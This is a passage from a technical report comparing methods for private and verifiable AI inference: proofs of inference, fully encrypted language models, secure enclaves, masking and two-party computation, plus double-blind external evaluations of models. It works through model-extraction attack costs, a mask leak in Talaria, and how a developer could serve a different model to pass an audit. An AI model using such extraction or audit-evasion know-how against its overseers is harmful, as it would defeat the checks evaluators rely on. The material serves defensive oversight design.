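FlashProve is also faster than Pal and colleagues' method, for which they claimed a speed advantage. When they combined their method with SIGMA, one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 131 tokens took 22 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, an older proof system. FlashProve handles about three times as many tokens per second as that combination, on a model with more than twice as many active parameters, though it used a newer graphics card.

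Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that each proof still takes the provider 72 to 94 times as much graphics-card time as the reply itself and fills 18.78 MB. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for about 16 million requests. A client could demand proofs for only one reply in a hundred, chosen after the replies have arrived. The provider's total computing would then be roughly double what it would be without proofs.

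A client could also accept weaker evidence. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its record of the computation and reveals a few numbers along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes. A single check may miss a false reply, so the method suits a client that sends many queries and can penalise a provider it catches. CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, applies a similar commit-and-audit approach to open-weight models.

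Proofs have limits that faster hardware won't remove. A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the ones the provider committed to, so somebody still has to test whether the committed model is any good. The software may also contain errors. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main security properties in the proof-checking language Lean, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

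FlashProve proves a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, but commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to prove ordinary floating-point replies by allowing each operation a small rounding margin. In about 3.8 million checks across five models, no honest computation fell outside the margins. These tests don't show how much a dishonest provider could change while staying within them.

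For a client with medical data, the most important limit is that the provider reads the input. *NanoZK* states that its proofs can hide the prompt from an outside auditor but not from the provider that runs the model.

### Proving a computation on ciphertexts

Encrypted split inference needs both protections at once. The server would have to prove that it applied the committed weights to a ciphertext it can't read. This is possible in principle because operations on ciphertexts are ordinary arithmetic on known numbers, but there is far more arithmetic to prove. The last layer of Hall and colleagues' digit network consists of 320 multiplications. A fresh ciphertext in that experiment holds about 33,000 numbers, and the server has to multiply every one of them at least once. That is about a hundred times as much work to prove, before counting rotations. Rotations and rescaling are also awkward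 to prove because they split numbers into digits or round them, and the proof must show that every digit and remainder lies in the right range.

No measured overhead is at hand for a network of this kind, but FlashProve's factor of 72 to 94 gives a rough idea of the scale. Applied to the server's computing time in three systems from earlier sections, it would give:

| Server part | Time without proof | Estimated time to prove |
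|---|---|---|
| Digit network, one linear layer | 0.097 s | 7 to 9 s |
| Digit network, two linear layers and a square | 4.17 s | 5 to 7 minutes |
| VGG16 after Block II | about 840 s per image | 17 to 22 hours |

The real factor could be several times higher or lower, because FlashProve is tuned for language models on graphics cards. Proving every query looks feasible only if the server runs just one or two layers, which is also when a client can most easily recover the server's weights.

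Merbaum and colleagues survey methods that need less computation. Some proofs specialise in matrix multiplication on encrypted data, and some schemes combine homomorphic encryption with Freivalds' check. In VERITAS, the client authenticates its data by encoding it with secret check values before encrypting, then testing those values after decrypting. This takes the server much less computation than a proof, but other researchers later broke VERITAS's main encodings for fully homomorphic encryption. Such checks are fragile because a server that can compute any function on ciphertexts may be able to locate the check values under encryption and leave them intact while it falsifies the rest. A secure enclave could instead attest to the code it runs, if the client trusts the chip's manufacturer.

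For a server part that is a single linear layer, there is also a simple test that needs no proof. Such a layer f satisfies

f(h + r) − f(r) + f(0) = f(h)

for any activation h and any random list r. The client can send h, h + r and r as separate queries in random order, ask for f(0) once, and see whether the replies fit together to within the encryption error. A server that makes up scores, or switches models between queries, will fail. One that always uses the same wrong layer will pass, and to catch that the client needs at least a few reference answers from someone who has run the real one.

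## Choosing between split encryption and the alternatives

Splitting a network reduces encrypted computation but reveals part of the model. Other methods protect the same secrets, and some have improved quickly. Lim and colleagues list four for language models: encrypting the whole computation, running it in a secure enclave, dividing it between parties with cryptographic protocols, and running the model on the user's own machine. This section covers full encryption first because splitting was meant to avoid its heavy computation.

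### Encrypting a whole language model

On 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, a research preview that runs all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on ciphertexts, using eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. According to De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, replies start within five seconds and continue at about two tokens per second, more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the rate as 1.7 tokens per second, so a 100-token reply takes about a minute. A prompt can have up to 128 tokens, and the prompt and reply together can have up to 513. The preview serves one user at a time and keeps no record of earlier questions.

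A 100-token reply uses about 1.4 MB of traffic. The prompt takes almost 0.5 MB of this, leaving about 9 KB per token of the reply. That is far too little to send encrypted scores for all of the model's roughly 128,000 possible tokens, so the server probably chooses each token under encryption. If the model were private, this would reveal less about its weights than returning the scores, which is what encrypted classifiers usually do.

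Belfort's public preview is good evidence of the speed of encrypted computation, but its users currently have no privacy from Belfort. Belfort explains that all preview users share one secret key, and it has published the seed from which anyone can generate that key. Its server receives every ciphertext, so the company could read any prompt sent to the preview. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, writes that "only the user holds the key" to read the answer, which is not true of the preview. Belfort warns people to submit only test data. It chose a shared key because the server needs about 45 GB of evaluation keys for every secret key. Testers have run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans to give every user or organisation a separate key in future releases.

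*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) gives a second measurement. It describes Themis, an open-source implementation that runs Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100. One pass over a 128-token prompt takes 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for an older packing method on the same hardware. The older method spent much of its time converting weights into the form needed to multiply ciphertexts. Themis arranges the slots so that the server can use each converted weight for several ciphertexts, which cut the conversion time in the first layer from 30.3 seconds to 1.1.

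One pass through the model takes six minutes and produces only the first token of a reply. The effect on quality is also uncertain. Replacing the non-linear functions with polynomials raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79, but Fan and colleagues measured this without encryption and left the figure for the encrypted model blank. Three encrypted runs of one prompt did produce the expected next token.

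Bel-0 handles prompts of the same length at least 70 times faster than Themis. Its eight processors, compared with one for Themis, can account for a factor of eight at most, so the rest must come from newer chips and better software.

### What faster encryption does to the case for splitting

Bel-0's speed makes an early split hard to justify for language models. It runs at 1.7 tokens per second, so each of its 32 layers takes about 18 milliseconds per token. If the client ran three layers, the server would save 55 milliseconds per token, but the owner would give the client 9% of the weights in the 32 layers. The client would also have to encrypt and upload a new activation for every token, which could take longer than the time saved.

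Early splits of image networks lose their advantage in the same way. The VGG16 split of Li, Zhang and Au would stop saving time if the cloud were about eleven times faster, and hardware may soon far exceed that speedup. Slashdot reports that Intel's Heracles chip for encrypted computing ran some tasks up to 5,000 times faster than a top server processor.

A split near the end of the network is still useful because it needs little equipment. Hall and colleagues ran an encrypted final layer on a laptop, and Nguyen and colleagues needed only about 7 MB of keys and other setup data. Bel-0 needs eight data-centre processors and 45 GB of keys per user. If the client's layers are already public, the owner gives up no secrecy by splitting after them, and full encryption would mostly hide weights that anyone can download.

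### Secure enclaves and attestation

In a secure enclave, the model computes on ordinary numbers. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access to it even from the machine's operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how such a system can protect both the user's data and the model's weights. (Pattern Labs is a security company, since renamed Irregular.)

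The client needs a way to know that it is talking to a real enclave running the promised software. Attestation provides this in four steps:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
2. It signs the fingerprints with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software.
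4. If they match, the client encrypts its prompt with a key that the enclave generated and that never leaves it.

The owner can protect the weights in the same way, by storing them encrypted and having a key server release the decryption key only to a machine that passes the check. The evidence should also cover the machine's settings. For example, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, checks that debugging is off and that the graphics processor is in its protected mode.

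Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. An approved program could still write prompts to a log, so somebody has to read the code.

Cohere already sells such a service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported on 16 September that the company had added enclaves, at no extra charge, to Model Vault, its service for customers who want a dedicated copy of a model. A program on the customer's side checks the attestation in every session and does not connect if the check fails. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the software images that run inside the enclave as open source. However, Kerner reported that Cohere was still planning to publish the full serving software, so customers should check how much of it they can inspect. Some firmware from the chip makers and cloud platforms remains closed.

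Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but has not released it as a service. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a small program called the loader decrypts prompts and weights and passes them to the AI chip. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. Most of the surrounding system never handles decrypted data, so it can change often. Sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

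Enclaves have known weaknesses. An attacker who shares the machine may infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use, and an attacker with physical access can measure power consumption or electromagnetic signals, or probe the chip directly. Cohere lists all of these as remaining risks. Physical attacks are a particular concern because the data centre's operator, one of the parties the enclave is supposed to keep out, has access to the hardware. A leaked signing key would be worse, since an attacker could use it to forge attestations for an unprotected machine.

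With homomorphic encryption, an attacker who takes over the server gets only ciphertexts. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was too immature for AI inference at the required scale and speed. Bel-0 weakens that judgement for small models, but the judgement still holds for the largest ones. Enclaves are the only method discussed here that hides both the prompt and the weights of a large model at practical speed. Enclaves can also host audits by outside evaluators.

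### Masking activations from inside an enclave

A provider with few protected processors can keep only the less demanding steps in the enclave and send the large multiplications to ordinary processors. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system that does this. A protected virtual machine, which the client verifies by attestation, handles the prompt, computes the softmax and normalisation, and chooses each token. An ordinary graphics processor holds the weights and multiplies masked activations by them.

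The virtual machine has to remove the mask afterwards without knowing the weights. In a small example, the activation is E = (5, 6) and the weight matrix W has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4). During setup, the virtual machine picks a public list P = (1, 2) and the processor returns

PW = (1 × 3 + 2 × 2, 1 × 1 + 2 × 4) = (7, 9).

For each token, the virtual machine draws a secret number, say 10, and adds 10 × P to the activation. It sends (15, 26) and receives (97, 119). Subtracting 10 × (7, 9) leaves (27, 29), which is EW. In the real system, P is a matrix with m rows, and each mask is a secret mixture of those rows. The model's output is bit-for-bit identical to the unprotected model's. In tests, the share of tokens that published attacks recovered fell from over 97.5% to 1.34% on average.

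But the algebra shows that the masks leak. In the example, the server knows that every mask is a multiple of (1, 2), so it can double the first number it receives and subtract the second:

2 × 15 − 26 = 4 = 2 × 5 − 6.

The mask cancels, so the server learns a fact about the true activation. If the activation has d numbers, the server learns d − m such facts about every token. In the first layer, each activation depends only on its own token, so the server can compute the same combinations for the whole vocabulary and look for a match. A few combinations would usually identify the token. Huang and colleagues say the masks look uniformly random to a server that knows P, which can't be true when m is smaller than d. The 1.34% is therefore the success rate of particular attacks, not a limit on what the server can learn.

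Setting m equal to d would close this leak, but then the virtual machine could solve for W from P and PW. Maverick's weights are public, so it avoids this conflict and can build masks from more columns than there are numbers in the activation. Merbaum and colleagues found a similar leak in an earlier system, Slalom at the Carnival.

The secrecy of Talaria's weights also depends on the enclave more than the proof suggests. Huang and colleagues prove that the client can't recover W from P and PW alone. But the virtual machine also has E and EW for every token, and d independent activations are enough to solve for W. The provider prevents this by allowing only approved software in the virtual machine. Talaria thus requires as much trust in the hardware as an ordinary enclave, and its masks protect the prompt less than an ordinary enclave would.

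Merbaum and colleagues report that MOSAIC, which has a similar aim, hides both the input and the weights from the ordinary processors. On the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it used three ordinary processors, and the trusted side took 43 milliseconds per token. MOSAIC adds noise to the results, which creates a small chance of error, and it doesn't check the ordinary processors' work. It could help an operator do more with a few trusted processors, but users still have to trust the enclave.

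### Two-party computation

Gazelle (2018) and Delphi (2020), the masking system described earlier, established the basic approach to private inference between a client and a server. Delphi moved most of the encrypted computation to a preparation phase that runs before the client has an input.

Later systems extended these ideas to transformers. Fan and colleagues list Iron, BOLT, BumbleBee and PUMA, the last of which ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. All of them need continuous communication during inference and exchange large amounts of data. This was worthwhile when interactive systems were much faster than full encryption, but that advantage is now in doubt for language models. SIGMA, in the combination tested by Pal and colleagues, took 22 seconds for one pass of a 7-billion-parameter model over 131 tokens. Bel-0 starts its reply to a prompt of nearly that length within five seconds,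 though on newer hardware.

Two-party protocols have two advantages over split encryption. They can hide every weight, and they can compare scores, so the client can receive a label instead of the scores. An owner who chooses them for these advantages needs a version that checks the client's masked values, as Muse does.

### Running an open-weight model locally

The model in Bel-0 is public. Its 8 billion weights take up about 8 GB at one byte each, so they fit on a consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Anyone with such a card can run the model privately without cryptography and be sure which model produced the answer. Encryption is worth considering only if the weights are secret or the model is too large for the user's hardware.

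Many open models are too large to run quickly on ordinary computers. Merbaum and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a laptop with 30 GB of memory, and a 128-token reply took almost an hour. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Anthropic's Claude models at web page design in July 2026, needs a GPU cluster that costs an estimated $550,000 to $1 million. A hospital group or a bank might pay that to keep its data in-house, but a single clinic would not.

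### A decision table

The first table compares what each method reveals and whom the two sides have to trust.

| Method | What the server's operator sees | What the client learns about the model | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split without encryption | Activations, which usually reveal a prompt | The client part and whatever the answers reveal | The operator, with the data |
| Split with encryption | Ciphertexts | The client part and whatever the scores reveal | The server, to run the promised layers |
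| Full encryption | Ciphertexts | Whatever the answers reveal | The server, to run the promised model |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted traffic | Whatever the answers reveal | Chip makers, firmware and the approved software |
| Masking from an enclave | Masked activations, which leak in Talaria | Whatever the answers reveal, if the enclave holds | The same as for an enclave |
| Two-party computation | Masked or encrypted values | Layer shapes and whatever the answers reveal | Both sides, to follow the protocol |
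| Local model | Nothing | Everything | The user's own machine |

In every row except the last, the operator also learns when the client sends a request and roughly how large it is. The performance figures in the second table come from different models and hardware, so they indicate only the scale.

| Method | Speed | Traffic | Largest model shown | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split without encryption | Three to five times slower than an ordinary service | One exchange per token | 7 billion parameters | The input isn't sensitive |
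| Split with encryption | 57 to 185 ms per image with one encrypted layer | 263 KB upload for a small image | An image transformer | The early layers are public and the private part is small |
| Full encryption | 1.7 tokens per second on eight B200s | 1.4 MB per 100-token reply, plus 45 GB of keys | 8 billion parameters | The client can't trust the hardware and can wait |
| Secure enclave | Ordinary arithmetic, at no extra charge from Cohere | Similar to an ordinary service | Commercial language models | The model is large and private |
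| Masking from an enclave | 43 ms of trusted computing per token (MOSAIC) | Heavy, so it needs links inside a data centre | 72 billion parameters | The operator has few protected processors |
| Two-party computation | 22 s for one pass over 131 tokens | Heavy, with many exchanges | 7 billion parameters | The network is small and the client should get only a label |
| Local model | Depends on the machine | None | Whatever fits | The weights are public and the model fits |

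### A hospital classifier with a small private head

Suppose a hospital has taken a public image network and trained new final layers, called a head, on its own patients' scans. A clinic wants to classify 50 images a day without sharing them. For each image, the clinic runs the public network on its own computer, encrypts the resulting activation of 512 numbers, and sends it to the hospital. The hospital's server then applies the ten-class head to the encrypted activation.

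The owner has to decide how many layers to put in the head. The table assumes hidden layers of 32 numbers and uses the message sizes and query counts worked out earlier. The count in the last row comes from extending the same attack to two squares.

| Head | Ciphertext sent | Queries for an exact copy | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 66 KB | 513 | 11 days |
| Two linear layers, one square | 262 KB | 3,126 | 9 weeks |
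| Three linear layers, two squares | 393 KB | about 67,000 | 3.7 years |

For the last row, the client first finds the 32-dimensional space on which the scores depend. The scores are now polynomials of degree 4, so measuring how they change in one direction takes four more queries from each starting point. Four starting points and 512 directions require 4 × (1 + 4 × 512) = 8,196 queries. The client then needs C(36, 4) = 58,905 more queries to determine the polynomials within that space. A better attack might need far fewer, so 3.7 years is not guaranteed.

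Of these options, three layers is the best choice. Noise flooding would add about 40 bits to the modulus, pushing this design past the limit for N = 8,192 and raising the upload to about 1 MB, which is still acceptable for a scan. The hospital should also set a query limit. The clinic can include a few images with trusted reference answers to catch a server that runs the wrong head.

Full encryption would add a great deal of computation to hide layers that are already public. An enclave is a strong alternative, because it could run a head of any design and return only the label. The choice between an enclave and split encryption depends on whether the clinic trusts the chip maker and the cloud operator with its patients' data. If it doesn't, encrypted split inference makes more sense here than in any other case.

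The hospital may not need either method. If its main worry is the privacy of the patients in the training data, it could train the head with differential privacy and give it to the clinic. The head would lose some accuracy, but the clinic could run everything locally. Encryption is worthwhile only if the hospital also wants to prevent others from copying the head.

### A proprietary large language model

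A law firm wants to use a company's language model on confidential contracts. The model has 400 billion parameters, and the company won't release them.

Splitting the model doesn't suit either side. The server could recover most of each contract from unencrypted activations. If the activations were encrypted, splitting would save little time unless the firm held a large share of the model. Even 3% of the weights would be 12 billion parameters, more than all of Llama 3.1 8B.

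Full encryption would hide the contracts and the weights, but it is too slow at this size. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, Bel-0's hardware would need about 29 seconds per token, or 49 minutes for a 100-token reply. Using only a fraction of the parameters for each token, as Llama 4 and some other large models do, wouldn't help much under encryption. The choice of parameters depends on the hidden data, so the server would have to compute with all of them.

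The remaining option is an enclave. Before sending a contract, the firm should confirm that its software checks both the main processor and the graphics processors in every session, and that someone independent has read the approved code. The company can still screen for misuse, which full encryption would make difficult. Anthropic suggests that the loader could run a prompt only after a safety classifier approves it.

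The two sides also have to agree on where the hardware will be. NVIDIA has published a design in which the model's owner delivers encrypted weights to the customer's own machines, which can decrypt them only after attestation. The contracts then never leave the firm's building, but the firm has physical access to the chips that hold the company's weights. If the hardware is in the company's data centre instead, the company has physical access to the chips that process the contracts. For models with dangerous capabilities, a RAND report cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic calls for enclaves with protection against physical attacks, which favours a site that the model's owner controls. A firm that can't accept such a site for its most sensitive contracts should run an open-weight model on its own hardware, even if that model is less capable.

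## Giving outside evaluators private access to a model

An outside evaluator testing a model for dangerous or biased behaviour wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer that has seen them can train the model to answer them well. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", since each side needs something the other wants to hide.

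If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can download them and run the test on its own machines. To test a private model, the evaluator usually has to send its questions through the developer's ordinary interface, where the developer can read them. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that promises don't prevent accidents. They cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. They also know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a test.

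Evaluators often get little access of any kind. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators face limited access, limited information and short deadlines. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

### Structured transparency and its five parts

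Hall and colleagues designed their encrypted split network as an example of structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses this term for systems that enforce agreed rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the totals, but nobody learns how a particular person voted.

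Such rules are hard to enforce because anyone who receives information can copy it, and because useful facts often come bundled with others. A driver's licence that proves someone's age also reveals their address. A trusted inspector can help, but sees everything and could misuse it. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) add the "edit problem", which is that someone may change a model after its audit without the users noticing.

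Trask, Bluemke and colleagues divide the task into five parts and illustrate them with a letter.

| Part | What it requires | In a letter | In a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The envelope | The developer can't read the questions, and the evaluator can't read the weights |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't reveal the inputs | Leaving out personal details | The replies don't give away the weights or training data |
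| Input verification | The inputs come from the stated source | The signature | The model and the questions are the announced ones |
| Output verification | The computation ran as agreed | The wax seal | The replies come from that model |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use alone | A safe that only the recipient can open | Both sides control what runs and who gets the result |

Encrypted split inference protects the evaluator's questions well, but it protects the model only partly, because the evaluator holds the early layers.

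Hall and colleagues see no output privacy risk to the client's data, since only the client receives the answer. The noise they add during training protects the training records but not the weights.

They rely on the signed credential described earlier to verify inputs. They leave the client's own data unchecked because nobody else uses the answer. That assumption fails in an evaluation because other people will read the published score, and those readers need to know that the evaluator used the questions it announced and didn't drop the ones the model handled well. The evaluator could publish a fingerprint of the question set in advance, but would also have to prove that its ciphertexts contained those questions.

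Output verification relies on the same credential, which can't show what the server ran. For flow governance, the two sides establish who is taking part by showing each other credentials for their roles before they start. However, the developer can't approve or refuse particular questions because it can't read them, and the evaluator can't stop the developer from changing the server part between queries.

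Overall, the design does one of the five jobs well, for one of the two parties.

### An evaluator with 1,000 secret prompts

Suppose a developer has a private language model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. It gives an evaluator the embedding table and the first three of the model's 32 layers. The evaluator has 1,000 secret prompts and wants a 100-token reply to each.

At the speed of Bel-0, the encrypted Llama model described earlier, the whole test would take about 18 hours on eight data-centre processors. The evaluator's three layers would save less than two hours.

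| | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | The weights of three layers, and all the replies | Who is testing, when, and roughly how long each request is |
| Doesn't learn | The other 29 layers, unless the replies reveal them | The prompts, the replies, or the score before publication |

If the server returns a score for every possible next token, the evaluator receives 100,000 lists of scores during the test. With activations of 4,096 numbers, about 42 replies would be enough for Carlini, Paleka and colleagues' attack on the final layer. The developer should therefore choose each token under encryption and return only that token.

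Suppose the evaluator judges 30 of the 1,000 replies harmful. Allowing for chance, the true rate for prompts of this kind is probably between 2% and 4%. The evaluator can reuse the prompts on the model's next version because the developer still hasn't seen them.

But the 3% applies only to the model that the server ran. Although encryption hides the prompts, the developer can recognize the evaluator by the account and keys, so a dishonest developer could run a more cautious model for this client alone. An unrelated model wouldn't work, because it couldn't use the activations from the released layers. But the developer could keep those three layers, retrain the other 29 to refuse more requests, and pass the test with a model that no customer uses. The evaluator could make this harder by signing up as an ordinary customer, if the developer sells the encrypted service to the public.

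Even if the developer is honest, the model being tested would differ slightly from the one the public uses. The encrypted version replaces functions such as softmax with polynomials, and the public service may add instructions and filters. The developer may also update the service soon after the test.

An evaluator's score is weak evidence about the public service unless something shows that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry that holds a fingerprint of each audited model. The deployed service would prove to its users that it runs a model with that fingerprint. It could do this with a proof of inference or an enclave with attestation.

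### What the access projects used

None of the projects below split a network or computed on encrypted activations, though three used later versions of the software from Hall and colleagues' experiment.

| Project | Tested | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Christchurch Call, 2023 | Recommendation logs from Dailymotion and LinkedIn | Remote execution |
| UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, with public questions | Enclave |
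| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, with public benchmarks | Enclave |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1, including its activations | Enclave |
| Google DeepMind and evaluators, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret prompts | Enclave |

The Christchurch Call is a coalition of governments and online services that formed after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. It wanted outside researchers to study whether recommendation algorithms spread extremist content. In OpenMined's pilot, four researchers wrote code using mock data and sent it to a server inside the company being studied. The company reviewed the code and ran it on the real logs, and the researchers received results protected by differential privacy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports one finding, that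 Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos.

*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, OpenMined's case study for the UK government, explains why OpenMined chose remote execution over three other ways of giving auditors access. An auditor with a copy of the model needs a lot of computing power, and the copy may drift from the live version. An auditor who works on site depends on the company's rules and resources. If the company builds a special interface for audits, it decides which audits are possible. With remote execution, researchers can write their own analysis, and the raw data never leaves the company.

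The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers to external oversight of AI systems". A pilot with four researchers and two platforms is too small to support that conclusion. The researchers studied logs of what the algorithms had recommended, so the pilot didn't test whether outsiders could safely query a secret model. The company also read the researchers' code, so their work wasn't secret from it, and it could refuse any question. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather refuse.

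### From a trial with GPT-2 to a test of Gemini

An evaluator with secret questions needs a place where neither side can read the other's material, so the later projects moved to enclaves. In 2024 OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic loaded a model and a set of biology questions into an enclave that ran only code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. Everything in the trial was already public, and the test set had five rows, according to Trask, Messing and colleagues. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial didn't achieve its main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

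Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI evaluation, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserved prompts from MLCommons's safety benchmark, AILuminate. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content in a local context.

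The procedure was as follows.

1. One side rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both sides check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads its prompts and its own code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
5. The enclave releases the result to whichever side they agreed on, or to both.

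Step 4 is difficult when the code is also secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would contain basic operations that can't send data out, such as adding two arrays of numbers, so an evaluator could accept code it can't read.

The pilot didn't achieve this. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code ran without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys.

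Another weakness of this pilot is that Google developed the model, owned the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators therefore had to trust the company they were hiding their prompts from. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but a different cloud provider and an independent attestation service would have given the evaluators stronger protection.

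The pilot still shows that a developer and an evaluator will use the same enclave, with the developer supplying a commercial model and the evaluator supplying unused prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite a compute overhead below 5% and say that most of the effort now goes into legal agreements and code review. But they don't report scores for Gemini or describe how a customer could check that the public service runs the tested weights.

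### Tying the audited model to the deployed one

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that makes this link. An auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator, and the rest of the protocol runs in enclaves.

- **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit enclave, another enclave compresses it. It then publishes a signed statement that links the fingerprints of the full and compressed versions.
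- **Audit.** The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model and produces a single score. It publishes a signed statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.
- **Use.** When a customer connects, a new enclave loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the published one. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the prompt and the reply to the model and its audit score.

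A developer can't pass the audit with one model and serve another to a customer who checks these signed statements. If a reply reveals a flaw that the audit missed, the customer can take the statement to the regulator.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors. They compressed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to four bits per weight and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy column shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

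| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure compares the graphics processor with four ordinary CPU cores outside an enclave. At the paper's own prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost comes from the enclave's lack of a graphics processor, and the paper projects a factor as low as five with newer hardware.

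The preparation step is a weakness because the signed statement shows only that the small model came from the large one, not that the two behave alike. Here the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, perhaps partly because it had a shorter context. On a test of toxic replies, the two scored 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of one prompt in 500. An auditor would have to measure this gap for each benchmark or test the full model. The same caution applies to a homomorphically encrypted version of a model.

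### Looking inside the model

Some evaluators want access to more than a model's replies. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings to find hidden risks. In June 2026, Tinfoil described a way to do this in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Tinfoil sells the enclaves involved, so this is a vendor's account. In the arrangement, which Tinfoil calls a "verifiable clean room", the auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and both receive proof of what ran.

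The Brussels think tank Pour Demain tried this on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors. A tool from the UK institute copied activations while the model ran. McCann-Sayles and Verma report an overhead of 33% to 38%. In their detailed figures, the overhead for GLM-5.1 is 33.4%, and the upper figure of 38.3% appears to come from another model.

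Both figures include only the slowdown that the enclave adds. The tool itself slows the run because it prevents the graphics processors from replaying a recorded sequence of instructions, so the main processor has to issue each instruction separately. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, this alone increased a run from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds. The enclave also encrypts the traffic between the processors, which increased the time to 2.168 seconds. A deep evaluation in an enclave therefore took almost five times as long as an ordinary run outside one. That is still practical for an audit, and the two researchers say that a better-designed tool would reduce the slowdown.

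Deep access also makes the weights easier to steal, because the evaluator may see both the inputs and the outputs of a layer. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes an interface that exposes signals useful for analysis while keeping the weights hidden. The interface also controls what data leaves, which limits how much an evaluator could extract.

### Why nobody chose encrypted splitting

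The Christchurch researchers didn't need encryption, because their code wasn't secret and the data was already on the company's servers.

In the other projects, the developer's main concern was protecting its weights. Splitting would have required it to hand over some of them to save a little time. Enclaves also run large models at close to normal speed, and attestation lets the evaluator verify outputs, which encryption does not. An evaluator that wants activations has another reason to avoid splitting. Under encryption, the server would have to return each activation in full, whereas an enclave can analyse them internally and release only a summary.

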